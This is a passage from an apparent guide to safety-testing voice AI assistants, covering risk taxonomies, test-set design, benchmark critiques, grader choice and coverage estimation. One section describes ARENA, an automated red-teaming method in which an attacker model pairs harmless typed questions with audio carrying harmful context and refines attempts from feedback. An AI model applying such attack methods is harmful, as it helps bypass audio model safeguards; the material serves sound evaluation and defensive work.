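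A harder objection to answer is that harms without a rule drop out of the taxonomy. *ConsisGuard* acknowledges that its own policy may be incomplete or ambiguous, which can cause failures. AudioGuard has a category called "other risks", but a grader can't tell from the label what belongs there. The pharmacy's procedure keeps findings without a rule on record and makes one person responsible for them. It can't help with a harm that no tester noticed, and the chief pharmacist may decide against a rule because it would be expensive to follow. Someone outside the chain, such as a patients' group, could review the cases where she decided against a rule.

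### A general taxonomy compared with voice risks

Several of the harms voice testers look for fall outside AILuminate's 12 hazards. Five of the hazards are physical (violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm). Five are non-physical (non-violent crimes, intellectual property, privacy, defamation and hate). The other two, specialised advice and sexual content, depend on the context. According to MLCommons, the published benchmarks cover text and, in a draft test of jailbreak resistance, text combined with images. They don't cover audio.

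| Voice risk | AILuminate | AudioGuard's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual words in a child's voice | Has a category for child sexual exploitation, but the text may not show that the speaker is a child | Child and sexual |
| Assistant copies a private caller's voice | No category | No label |
| Politician's cloned voice gives a false voting date | Electoral advice, if there is no disclaimer; the voice makes no difference | The politician's identity and misinformation |
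| Scream or gunshot without words | No category | Distress or gunfire |
| Assistant judges a caller's intelligence by voice | No category | No label |
| Assistant gives a wrong dose with a disclaimer | Acceptable | Possibly unauthorized advice |

Some of these gaps don't require a new category. In a pilot study with images, MLCommons paired the question "Should I drink this?" with a photograph of a bleach bottle. The harm still fits under suicide and self-harm, but the grader needs to see the photograph to recognize it. Similarly, AILuminate already has a category that covers sexual words in a child's voice, but the grader has to hear the voice to apply it. An assistant that copies a caller's voice needs a new category and a new rule, because none of the 12 hazards covers it.

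The general list also includes risks that AudioGuard's labels lack, such as intellectual property and defamation. Both matter for audio, since an assistant might perform a copyrighted song or make false claims about someone in a cloned voice.

A voice team could therefore use AILuminate's written boundaries for harms that come from the words and write its own rules for harms that depend on sound. It would also need to change any general rule that doesn't suit its service. The pharmacy might replace the rule on disclaimers with this one: "The assistant gives only the dose printed in the leaflet, and a warning does not excuse a wrong dose."

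## Turning risk categories into repeatable tests

The pharmacy now has a rule about doses and a recording of the assistant breaking it, on the call from the kitchen with the fan. Replaying that call after every update would show only whether the assistant still fails with that syrup in that kitchen. To find out whether it gives wrong doses in general, the team needs recordings that cover other medicines, voices and rooms, and a fixed way of marking the replies.

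### From one call to a test set

The assistant may have misheard "quince" (15) as "cinco" (5), so the pharmacists list other numbers that callers and machines confuse, such as "fifteen" and "fifty" in English or "sesenta" and "setenta" in Spanish. They write 20 questions in each language and note the leaflet's dose and the reply that would pass beside each one. Five people each read every question three times, once in a quiet room, once next to a fan and once on a busy street, which gives 600 recordings.

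Those 600 recordings contain only 40 different questions. If the assistant gets the dose of one medicine wrong, it may fail all 15 recordings of that question, and 15 failures will look like a widespread problem. The team should report how many questions the assistant failed as well as how many recordings.

In its guide to evaluating voice agents, OpenAI advises developers to add difficulty one step at a time, starting with synthetic audio and a single controlled request, then moving to saved recordings of people. If the pharmacy's assistant fails on a clean synthetic voice, the team knows the fan isn't the only cause.

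Half of the questions should be hard benign cases. An assistant that told every caller "No, that's too much" would pass every question about an overdose, and only questions about a correct dose would reveal the problem. The most useful benign case differs from the violation in one detail. In this example, the same mother asks about 5 ml with the same fan running.

The proportion of benign cases also affects how the results look. OpenAI tested the classifier that stops GPT-4o from copying voices on clips in other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and a variety of human recordings. It reported a precision of 0.96 in English, but not the mix of acceptable and unacceptable clips. If there were 100 of each, the classifier would have caught all 100 wrong voices and raised about 4 false alarms. At those rates, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contains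 a wrong voice, it would catch 10 wrong voices in 10,000 conversations and interrupt about 400 acceptable ones, so its precision would be about 2%. If OpenAI's test had a larger share of benign clips than this example assumes, the false-alarm rate would be lower than 4%. The pharmacy can avoid this uncertainty by reporting false alarms as a share of acceptable calls.

Before anyone uses the test, two people who haven't seen the script should listen to each recording and write down the dose they hear. If neither can make it out, the team should change the expected answer to asking the caller to repeat the number. The team should also check the grader on some replies whose correct marks the team already knows.

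Finally, the team withholds ten questions, with all their recordings, from the engineers. Withholding only a few recordings of every question would be a weaker check, because an engineer who has fixed the answer about one syrup will probably have fixed it for all five voices.

### Reading text tests aloud

Developers of voice models usually have many text tests already. For GPT-4o, OpenAI converted such tests to speech with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech model. It scored only the words of the replies unless it was testing the sound itself. Converting text tests gave OpenAI many more tests than it could have recorded, but the company acknowledged three limits.

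Text-to-speech can spoil a test question, because equations and code are awkward to read aloud and text that relies on spacing or symbols loses information. OpenAI avoided or rewrote such material, which few people would speak to an assistant. It warned that an apparent mistake by GPT-4o might still come from Voice Engine, the text-to-speech model. In the pharmacy's test, a synthetic voice might read "5–10 ml" as "five ten millilitres".

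Synthetic callers may also sound different from real ones. OpenAI tested a range of accents, and GPT-4o did only marginally worse on knowledge and common-sense questions spoken in those voices than on questions spoken in the preset ones. The company noted that differences in intonation, emotional tone, background noise and cross-talk could still change the model's behaviour.

The last limit is that a transcript of the reply leaves out its sound, so OpenAI suggested using audio classifiers as well.

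A team can listen to a sample to catch misread questions, and add a classifier to catch strange replies. Making synthetic callers realistic is harder because the team first has to know how its real callers sound.

The main GPT-4o results from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest.

| What OpenAI tested | Comparison | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe output | Text and audio | 0.95 and 0.93 |
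| Not refusing acceptable requests | Text and audio | 0.81 and 0.82 |
| Refusing to identify a speaker by voice | Early and released versions | 0.83 and 0.98 |
| Identifying a speaker when the words give the answer | Early and released versions | 0.70 and 0.83 |
| Handling questions about a speaker's traits | Early and released versions | 0.60 and 0.84 |

The similar scores for text and audio suggest that GPT-4o's training to refuse harmful requests carried over to speech. It is less clear how often the model failed, because OpenAI also published higher figures for safe output without explaining the difference. Depending on which figures are right, either about 7% of spoken replies were unsafe or almost none were.

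The trait score combines questions GPT-4o should refuse with questions it should answer cautiously. A score of 0.84 doesn't show whether the mistakes were rash guesses or unnecessary refusals, which need opposite fixes. The two rows on identifying speakers avoid this problem because one covers refusals and the other covers answers.

### Real requests and invented ones

For GPT-Live in 2026, OpenAI built one test set from real conversations and another from invented prompts. The real conversations came from users who had agreed to share their recordings. OpenAI checked their permissions, took steps to remove personal information, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and assessed its safety. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model received the recording or only the transcript. If the model received only the transcript, the set contains real wording but doesn't test the effect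 of a real voice.

For the synthetic set, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its policies and gave them to the models as speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model that previously powered ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are better.

| Category | Production, old model | Production, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, old model | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
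| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, showed a similar pattern. On production prompts about illicit behaviour, for example, it scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for its predecessor.

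GPT-Live-1 improved greatly on the invented prompts about emotional reliance but did slightly worse on the real ones. OpenAI calls the two sets complementary. The invented prompts cover clear risks, including some that are rare in ordinary use, so a high score shows that the training works on deliberate examples. The real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. OpenAI says failures in these conversations can be subtler and less severe. Emotional reliance may show the difference between the sets most clearly because dependence tends to build up over many exchanges, which a short invented prompt can't easily reproduce.

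OpenAI reports that the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 isn't statistically significant, but the model may still have got worse. In a simple test that treats the two scores as independent, a fall of this size would be significant at the usual 5% level with about 270 prompts or more. The set was therefore probably smaller, and a real decline can easily go undetected in a small set. If the fall is real, failures rose from 12 to 18 per 100 prompts. OpenAI had made emotional reliance a priority after early red-teaming, so it would be worth collecting more real conversations on that subject.

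None of these figures shows how often users get an unsafe answer, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and didn't weight them by how common they are.

### When an old model's failures become the test

OpenAI built the production set around cases where its existing voice models were not yet giving ideal responses. This focuses effort where it is needed, but it can also make a new model look better than it is.

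Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded requests, of which 200 are hard. Its old and new models are equally safe. Each always answers the 800 easy requests correctly and fails each hard request half the time, at random. The developer runs the old model once, gets about 100 failures, and makes those requests the new test.

| Method | Old model passes | New model passes | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
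| Keep the old model's original results | 0 of 100 | About 50 of 100 | 50 points |
| Run both models afresh on the test | About 50 of 100 | About 50 of 100 | None |

The apparent 50-point gain comes entirely from choosing requests that the old model had done badly on by chance. Rerunning the old model on those requests removes the gain.

OpenAI seems to have done this. It says the comparison figures come from the latest versions of the older models, and those models score well above zero on a test set built around their own weaknesses. A score of 0.96 on sexual content also suggests that many replies OpenAI considered less than ideal still counted as safe.

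Rerunning doesn't help when the failures are consistent. Suppose the old model always fails on 100 requests that mix English and Spanish, and the new one always fails on 100 others that contain slang. Over the full 1,000 requests, they are equally safe. On a test made only from the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100% on every run. Each would score 50% on a test made from both models' failures.

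The increase from 0.74 to 0.97 on illicit behaviour may well be a real improvement where the old model was weak. But the production set is less likely to include requests that expose weaknesses only the new model has. OpenAI's testers looked for new failures in GPT-Live, though the company doesn't say whether it added any of them to either test set. A developer could also draw a random sample of requests before looking at any model's answers, and use it alongside the difficult set.

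### How AudioSafetyBench was built

OpenAI's sets test an assistant's replies. AudioSafetyBench, which Kang and colleagues built from their policy-based taxonomy, tests whether a filter labels recordings correctly. One part contains speech in which the voice and the words may be risky together. Another contains harmful sounds without speech, and a third, named after the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs, has more realistic red-teaming clips.

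The benchmark has 13,535 items in English. Its content subset contains 4,275 unsafe items and 4,275 hard benign ones, so a filter that blocked everything would be right only half the time.

Translating 1,350 English items into 16 other languages added 21,600 items to the multilingual speech and content collection, bringing it to 30,150. More than 70% of the collection therefore repeats the ideas in those 1,350 originals, much as the pharmacy's 600 recordings repeat 40 questions.

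AudioGuard's text filter, trained only on English examples, still did worse on the Spanish and Hindi translations than in English. Its F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1, was 0.86 in English, 0.69 in Spanish and 0.56 in Hindi. The researchers emphasise that training improved the score in all 17 languages, including Hindi, where the untrained model scored 0.42. For a service with Spanish-speaking callers, the remaining gap between English and Spanish matters more than that improvement.

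The researchers report 100% agreement between their three annotators on the retained set, but they had discarded every example on which the annotators disagreed, which guarantees that result. Three people who labelled clips "safe" or "unsafe" by tossing coins would all agree on about a quarter of them, and keeping only those clips would also give 100% agreement. The share of examples the annotators disagreed on before any were removed would be a useful measure of their consistency.

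### Checking the published scores

A filter gets credit for a clip on AudioSafetyBench only if its sound label and its content label are both right. For clips without speech, only the sound label counts. The last column averages the published scores on four other benchmarks, one of which two of the AudioSafetyBench researchers had helped create.

| System | Speech | Sounds without speech | ElevenLabs clips | Other benchmarks |
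|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 0.832 | 0.876 | 0.890 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.357 | 0.749 | 0.732 | 0.84 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.289 | 0.720 | 0.400 | 0.82 |

AudioGuard leads on every benchmark, but its average advantage over Gemini 3 falls from about 25 points on the researchers' own three sets to 4 points on the others. Some advantage on their own sets is expected, since AudioGuard was trained on their taxonomy. The other benchmarks also contain fewer of the voice combinations it was designed to catch.

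Some of the figures contradict each other. If a clip counts only when both labels are right, the combined score can't be higher than the score for either label alone. But AudioGuard's combined score on the ElevenLabs clips is 0.890, and its sound-only score is 0.790. The two scores should be identical on clips without speech, but Gemini 3 has 0.749 in one table and 0.573 in another, and GPT-Audio has 0.720 and 0.452.

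Kang and colleagues may have used different clips for the two tables, applied the rule differently or made a copying error. AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 on the ElevenLabs clips by 16 points if the combined score is right and by 6 if the sound-only score is, so anyone who relies on the scores should check the latest version of the paper. The paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, links to no dataset that outsiders could use to check the scores, though the researchers may have released one elsewhere.

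The test could also penalize the other models for refusing to identify speakers. Each model had to name the celebrity speaking, or answer "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", and then judge the content. OpenAI may have trained GPT-Audio, like GPT-4o, to refuse to identify people by their voices. A model trained this way would answer "Unknown Speaker" and lose the mark, even if it judged the words correctly. An explicit refusal would also fail, because the researchers accepted only replies in an exact format.

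This could explain much of the gap on speech. When the researchers scored only content safety, Gemini 3 got 0.934 and AudioGuard 0.936, so nearly all of AudioGuard's 47-point lead in the combined score comes from labelling voices. Its sound detector was trained on a fixed list of public figures, while the other models' instructions included no list of names or reference recordings. A fairer test would report results for children's voices separately, since recognising that a speaker is a child doesn't require identifying anyone. For celebrities, testers could supply a reference recording, ask whether the two voices match, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

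### Choosing a grader

The pharmacy also has to choose a grader for its 600 recordings. Different kinds of failure need different graders.

| Grader | What it receives | What it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model or written rules | Transcript | Wrong doses, disclosed medicines | Copied voices, words lost in transcription |
| Sound classifier | Recording | Particular voices and noises it was trained to detect | The meaning of the words, sounds without a label |
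| Audio model | Recording, sometimes with a transcript | Combinations of voice and words | Meaning, if it reacts to a striking delivery |

Automatic transcription can make a grader miss more unsafe cases even when the harm lies in the words. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared text and audio models as safety graders for multi-turn spoken conversations. The text model LLaMA caught 45.7% of unsafe cases (its sensitivity) when given exact transcripts, but between 28.2% and 28.8% when given transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper. It correctly passed about 92% of safe cases (its specificity) with either kind of transcript.

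A low sensitivity can be hard to notice because false alarms may cancel out the missed cases in the total. If *p* is the true failure rate, the grader reports a rate of

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.28 and a specificity of 0.92 correctly flags 28 of them and wrongly flags 72 of the 900 safe ones. Its 100 flags give the correct failure rate of 10%, even though 72 of them are wrong and it missed 72 unsafe conversations. An engineer who used those flags to decide what to repair would spend most of the time on safe conversations.

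Giving the grader the audio doesn't necessarily solve this. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, at least one audio model caught notably fewer unsafe cases when it had only the audio. The study doesn't name a best grader, and recommends reporting the model together with the type of input and the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

*When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) investigated what audio models respond to in a voice. It tested sarcasm detection, not safety, using clips from English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. When Qwen3-Omni received the audio as well as the transcript, false alarms rose by 9.8% of all clips in English and 8.6% in Chinese. The abstract says detection of real sarcasm did not improve, but the detailed results show that missed sarcasm fell by 7.5% of clips in English and 9.7% in Chinese. Audio seems to have made the model more likely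 to call a clip sarcastic, whether or not it was.

The false alarms tended to have high pitch and irregular pauses. Real sarcasm in the English clips was usually lower in pitch than ordinary speech, so the model was responding to a stereotype of expressive delivery. To test this, Chen and colleagues took non-sarcastic clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened some pauses. The two Qwen models then labeled 19% to 61% of the clips sarcastic, depending on the model, the language and the type of input. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 5% to 17% sarcastic.

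The highest rate came from audio that had been filtered to remove the words and then paired with a transcript, which is an unusual way to use a grader. The clips were also performances for television. The study can't show how often a safety grader would mistake an excited caller for a dangerous one, but it gives developers an easy test. They can take recordings that the grader has passed, change only the pitch and pauses, and grade them again. They should also regrade the unaltered recordings, because a model may change some of its answers even when the sound is the same.

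Sound classifiers need a similar test with background noise. When Kang and colleagues mixed noise into their speech clips, AudioGuard's combined score fell from 0.832 to 0.793. They used only ten noise recordings, so a pharmacy whose customers call from kitchens and cars should add recordings of those settings.

For wrong doses, the grader can take the caller's words from the script, because the pharmacy's staff wrote the questions. Only the assistant's reply needs transcribing, so a speech recogniser can't turn the caller's "quince" into "cinco" before the grader sees it. A voice classifier can check for copied voices. An audio model can grade the calls from children, with a person listening to every failure and a random sample of the passes. The person should grade the sample without seeing the model's grades.

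### Searching automatically for more cases

Writing test cases by hand is slow, and a fixed set gets easier to pass as developers train against it. Automated red-teaming uses a program that generates new attempts and learns from the replies. *ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to attacks in which the typed question looks harmless and the recording supplies the harmful context.

Researchers based 2,000 training examples on AudioGuard's taxonomy. The context came from speech in 1,200 examples and from other sounds in 800. An attacking language model trained on these examples wrote a question and a description of a sound, and other software produced the audio. If the target model refused, misheard the clip or only described it, the attacking model received feedback and tried again, up to 30 times.

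The researchers used one grader, MD-Judge, to guide the search and another, Llama Guard 3, to decide the final result. This separation matters because a program that searches for high scores will also find the grader's mistakes. If the same grader produced the final score, those mistakes would count as successful attacks.

The final test used 520 harmful aims from AdvBench, a text benchmark that the researchers had kept out of training. ARENA succeeded on 87.9% of them against Audio Flamingo 3, 75.4% against GPT-Audio, 71.5% against Qwen2-Audio and 68.1% against MiMo-Audio. Without refinement, the success rate against the three open models was 23% to 30%.

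He and colleagues credit the feedback for this increase, but repeated attempts would raise the success rate even without feedback. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 94% of the time. Attempts at the same aim aren't independent, so this figure is too high, but the comparison still needs a condition in which the attacker makes the same number of fresh attempts without feedback. The published tests vary the number of refinement rounds but don't include that condition. Making 16 versions of the same sound instead of one also raised the success rate on Audio Flamingo 3 from 70% to 95%.

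The graders are also not fully separate. Llama Guard 3 rejects openly unsafe questions during the search and then checks the questions again for the final score, so ARENA's pass rate of 96% to 100% on that check is largely a result of the filtering, like the perfect agreement in AudioSafetyBench.

The taxonomy shaped the training examples but not the final test, which used AdvBench. AdvBench was written for text, and the researchers group its aims under headings such as cybersecurity, fraud and weapons. The results therefore provide no evidence about copied voices or sexual words in a child's voice. The final grader couldn't have judged those harms reliably anyway, because it receives the clip's intended content, the target model's description of the audio, and the answer, but not the audio itself.

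A developer could instead give such a program a list of aims taken from its own audio categories, with a grader that receives the audio where the category requires it. People would then listen to the successful attacks, discard any the grader had wrongly counted as successes, and add the rest to the fixed test set, along with a benign version of each. The developer would have to search again for each new model. When He and colleagues replayed successful attacks unchanged against a different model, between 37% and 68% succeeded, so the saved attacks would miss failures that a fresh search could find.

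## Judging how much of the risk was covered

A new search will usually find something the last one missed, so a developer needs some way to judge how much remains. Counting testers, languages or prompts isn't enough, because coverage is the share of the total risk that was tested, and these counts don't measure the total. GPT-4o's testers spoke 45 languages between them, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone asked about self-harm in Tamil, or whether the only Tamil speaker worked solely on copyright. Similarly, ten thousand prompts may contain only a few hundred distinct ideas.

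### A grid of possible tests

To get a total, a team can list the features that might change a result and multiply the number of options for each. The audio benchmark and filter by Kang and colleagues supply 15 content categories, 17 languages and four deployment situations. Suppose the team adds three types of voice (ordinary adult, child, public figure), five acoustic conditions (quiet room, street noise, other people talking, echo, bad line) and two conversation lengths (one exchange or several). The grid then has

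15 × 17 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 30,600 cells.

If the campaign records 6,500 conversations, 79% of the grid will be empty even if no two fall in the same cell. In practice, many will fall in the same cells. If half were in English with ordinary adults in quiet rooms, those 3,250 conversations would share 120 cells.

The team can drop the 7,650 cells for longer conversations with services that screen voice-cloning samples or check finished speech, because nobody holds a conversation with either service. Other cells are possible but unlawful to test, such as some that combine a child's voice with sexual content. The team should keep these in the total and mark them untested, because some attackers will try them even though they're illegal.

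A filled cell may also be weak evidence that a risk was covered. The model might answer differently on a second try. Machine-translated prompts, like those in AudioSafetyBench, fill a language's cell without testing risks specific to its speakers. The percentage of cells filled also weights all cells equally, although missing a suicide risk matters more than missing a misquoted song.

### Testing every pair

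Few teams can fill 30,600 cells. Software engineers often deal with this problem by using pairwise testing, in which every option for one feature meets every option for each other feature at least once. A conversation with a child who asks about drugs in Hindi on a bad line covers several pairs, including child with Hindi and drugs with a bad line. The team needs at least 255 conversations, because the two longest lists, 15 categories and 17 languages, form 255 pairs, and a conversation with one category and one language covers only one of them. The grid has 774 pairs in all, but each conversation covers 15, so software can fit the remaining pairs into the same conversations.

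*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, explains that this approach relies on most failures needing only a few features to combine. Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three. Suppose a model handles self-harm badly only when a child raises it in Hindi. In a set of 255 conversations, only one covers self-harm in Hindi, and the voice in it may well not be a child's. The set leaves two-thirds of the 765 combinations of category, language and voice untested. Covering every combination of three features takes at least 1,275 conversations, and covering every combination of four takes at least 5,100. *STELLAR* (2026), which tests applications built on language models, found a full grid infeasible and used four-way combinations as one of its baselines.

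In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what such shortcuts miss by testing every combination of their picture and wording changes. They gave four fairly small open models 1,500 questions about pictures. They altered each picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and the wording in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which made 400 combinations per question.

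They then tested combinations of alterations on the questions that a model had answered correctly both in their original form and with each alteration alone. Qwen3-VL failed 26% of these questions under at least one combination, but it failed only 0.4% of the combined tests, so an average failure rate would have made the problem look negligible. When they reran the failures of the two Qwen models, about 90% recurred.

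With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise sets found 51% to 57% of the affected questions, depending on the model, and random choice found 40% to 46%. Testing the strongest alterations first found 61% to 68%. Starting with the combinations on which the other three models had failed most often found 66% to 80%, the best result for any method that didn't use the tested model's own results.

These were mistakes in ordinary question answering, so the percentages don't apply to safety. "Strongest first" is also hard to apply to voices, since a child's voice isn't a stronger version of an adult's. But a voice team can start with the combinations that made its previous model fail, as long as it goes on to test others.

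### Assigning testers to cells

Without instructions, testers tend to look for failures that are familiar or easy to find. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this when they tested one of Google's text models. For each conversation, software wrote instructions that specified which rule the tester should try to make the model break, how aggressively to attack, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. The tester chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group defined by race, gender or both. In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations this way.

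The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, for whom the researchers couldn't recruit enough participants. Testing combinations of race and gender proved worthwhile, because the model's failures on particular pairings didn't follow from its results for each separately.

Weidinger and colleagues also matched testers and annotators to the groups that the attacks targeted. Annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as both 30% and 39%, and neither is consistent with 41% for each rule.) Members of a group were not significantly better than outsiders at making the model fail, so matching affected the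 grading more than the attacks in this campaign. The researchers argue that the people a remark targets have the best claim to judge it, though a higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate.

Testers who follow a grid may miss features it leaves out. The researchers compared a sample of their conversations with 3,165 that real users had flagged as undesirable. Of the flagged conversations, 426 fell into a cluster about image analysis and software that contained none of the researchers' sample. They had set out to test social harms, so this gap wasn't a failure of the method, but readers couldn't detect it from the figure of 8,360 conversations alone.

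### RedVox and the gap between languages

Language is one of the longest lists in the grid, and developers report little about it. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation for 38 speech models. Only 11 came with a safety evaluation that named the languages tested, and only three of those (8% of all the models) tested languages other than English.

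The RedVox benchmark uses real voices in English, German, Spanish, Italian and French. Fifty-two researchers from seven European institutions volunteered to adapt prompts from two existing text collections, one on crime, weapons, drugs, self-harm and sexual content, and the other on stereotypes.

Each prompt has two main versions. In the speech version, a person says the harmful part aloud and the model receives it with a short typed question, such as "Any advice on how to do it?" In the text version, the whole request is typed and comes with six seconds of irrelevant audio, which may be silence, background noise or a babble of voices. The researchers also tested the typed requests with no audio.

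Using transcripts of the speech, GPT-5.5 graded each reply as safe, controversial, unsafe or "safe by accident", meaning the tested model gave a harmless answer because it had misunderstood the request. Its grades matched human labels well on a set of 250 replies. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies across all versions with audio.

| Model | English | German | Spanish | Italian | French |
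|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 | 13 | 19 | 12 | 15 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 12 | 15 | 26 | 17 | 16 |
| Voxtral | 14 | 24 | 28 | 26 | 28 |

Overall, 5.1% of replies were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. The gap was smaller for controversial replies, at 10.3% in English and 13.0% in the other languages. These were most common for stereotypes. Models agreed, for instance, that Germans are hard-working and always on time. GPT-realtime-2 had the fewest unsafe replies, but 9.9% of its replies were safe only by accident, so better comprehension could expose more failures.

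The gap in the weaker models is wide enough to take seriously, but the figures for individual languages come from few speakers. Only half of the participants let the researchers publish their recordings, and the results use only the published entries, 3,414 of 6,118. Spanish and French have three speakers each, and English has ten. The share of stereotypes also varies by language, from 21% of entries in French to 37% in Spanish. Savoldi and colleagues compared the published entries with the full set and found that the models ranked almost identically, though the mix of grades in Spanish differed slightly.

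Speech produced the most unsafe and controversial replies, between 10% and 44% depending on the model. But the spoken requests were also split in two and sometimes reworded, so speech itself may not explain the whole difference. Adding silent or noisy recordings to a typed request gives a cleaner comparison because the request stays the same. These recordings raised the share of harmful or controversial replies from the open models, by up to 20 percentage points for Voxtral, though only one kind of audio raised it for Qwen3-Omni. The effect of speech was mixed in *VoxSafeBench*, so a team should test both text and speech.

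Accent had little or no measurable effect on five of the eight models. GPT-realtime-2 showed the largest effect, apparently because it misunderstood non-native speakers of English more often.

Savoldi and colleagues say they left out lower-resource languages, multi-turn conversations, deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards, requests made entirely in speech, and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Adding voices would also be difficult, since 61.5% of the participants they surveyed were uncomfortable with releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things, and 56.4% felt more responsible for harmful words when they spoke them than when they wrote them.

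### Estimating what nobody has found

A grid shows how many situations testers tried. A team can also estimate how many types of failure it hasn't found yet, using the methods ecologists use to estimate the number of undiscovered species. If testers have seen many types only once, there are probably others they haven't seen.

Suppose a campaign has 400 findings in 60 types, of which 18 types have occurred once and nine twice. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented during their wartime codebreaking, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, gives the chance that the next finding will be of a new type:

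*f*<sub>1</sub> / *n* = 18 / 400 = 4.5%,

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen once and *n* the number of findings. A second formula, Chao1, estimates a minimum for the total number of types. With *S* for the types already found and *f*<sub>2</sub> for those seen twice, it gives

*S* + *f*<sub>1</sub>² / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>) = 60 + 18² / 18 = 78.

At least 18 types are therefore probably still missing. Together they account for 4.5% of findings, so if they are equally common, each turns up about once in every 400 findings. Another 400 findings would reveal about 11 of them, any of which could be serious despite being rare.

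The 4.5% is the chance per finding, not per conversation. If testers held 6,500 conversations and each of the 400 findings came from a different one, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new type is 18 in 6,500, or about 0.3%.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error is no more than 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln 80 / *n*). For 400 findings, this is about 26 percentage points, so the guarantee can only rule out a true figure above roughly 30%. The error will usually be much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every mix of rare and common types.

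### Why adaptive testers break the estimates

Both formulas treat findings as independent draws from a source that stays the same, but a good tester who finds something odd tries it again. Suppose testers had immediately repeated nine of the 18 types seen once and logged each a second time. The log would then hold 409 findings, with nine types seen once and 18 seen twice. Good-Turing would drop to 2.2% and Chao1 to about 62, although nobody had tested anything new. Deleting duplicates causes the opposite error. If the team keeps one entry per type, every type appears once and Good-Turing gives 100%.

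Software testers face the same difficulty in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (2018) applied both estimators to fuzzing and studied the bias that arises when a fuzzer uses earlier results to choose its next inputs. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls this "adaptive bias" and treats it as an inherent problem of such fuzzers.

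One call can also produce several findings. For example, an assistant might copy the caller's voice and use it to read out someone else's medicines. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, studied the same problem in software, where one unusual run can reach a thousand new pieces of code. Counting each piece separately can produce a "probability" above 1. They instead counted the runs that reached at least one piece of code that no other run reached, and divided by the total number of runs. In tests on eight programs, this estimate's typical error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A red team can likewise count calls instead of findings.

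The result also depends on how finely the team divides its types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies these estimators to language model output, notes that treating paraphrases as separate items inflates the number of items seen only once. If the pharmacy split "wrong dose" into a type for each medicine, it would appear to have far more types left to discover.

Finally, the estimates cover only failures that this group of testers could have found. *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web--Knowledge--Web Pipeline* (2026) reports a Chao1 estimate that a program searching the web for suppliers had found 16.4% of them, but the program had found only 9.7% of the companies on a separate industry list. The two figures refer to different sets of companies. A red team's estimate also refers to a limited set of failures. If nobody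 in the campaign speaks Hindi, that set excludes failures that occur only in Hindi.

A team can avoid some of these problems by setting aside part of the campaign for estimation. Before testing starts, it draws perhaps 1,000 cells at random and assigns one conversation to each, with no follow-up until the set is complete. Estimates from these conversations apply to the whole grid, but only to failures that these testers can produce and recognise. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good-Turing to estimate how often a deployed system will meet situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. This may be more useful to a team that has tested some situations only a few times, such as one with just two tests in Hindi.

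### Dividing the hours

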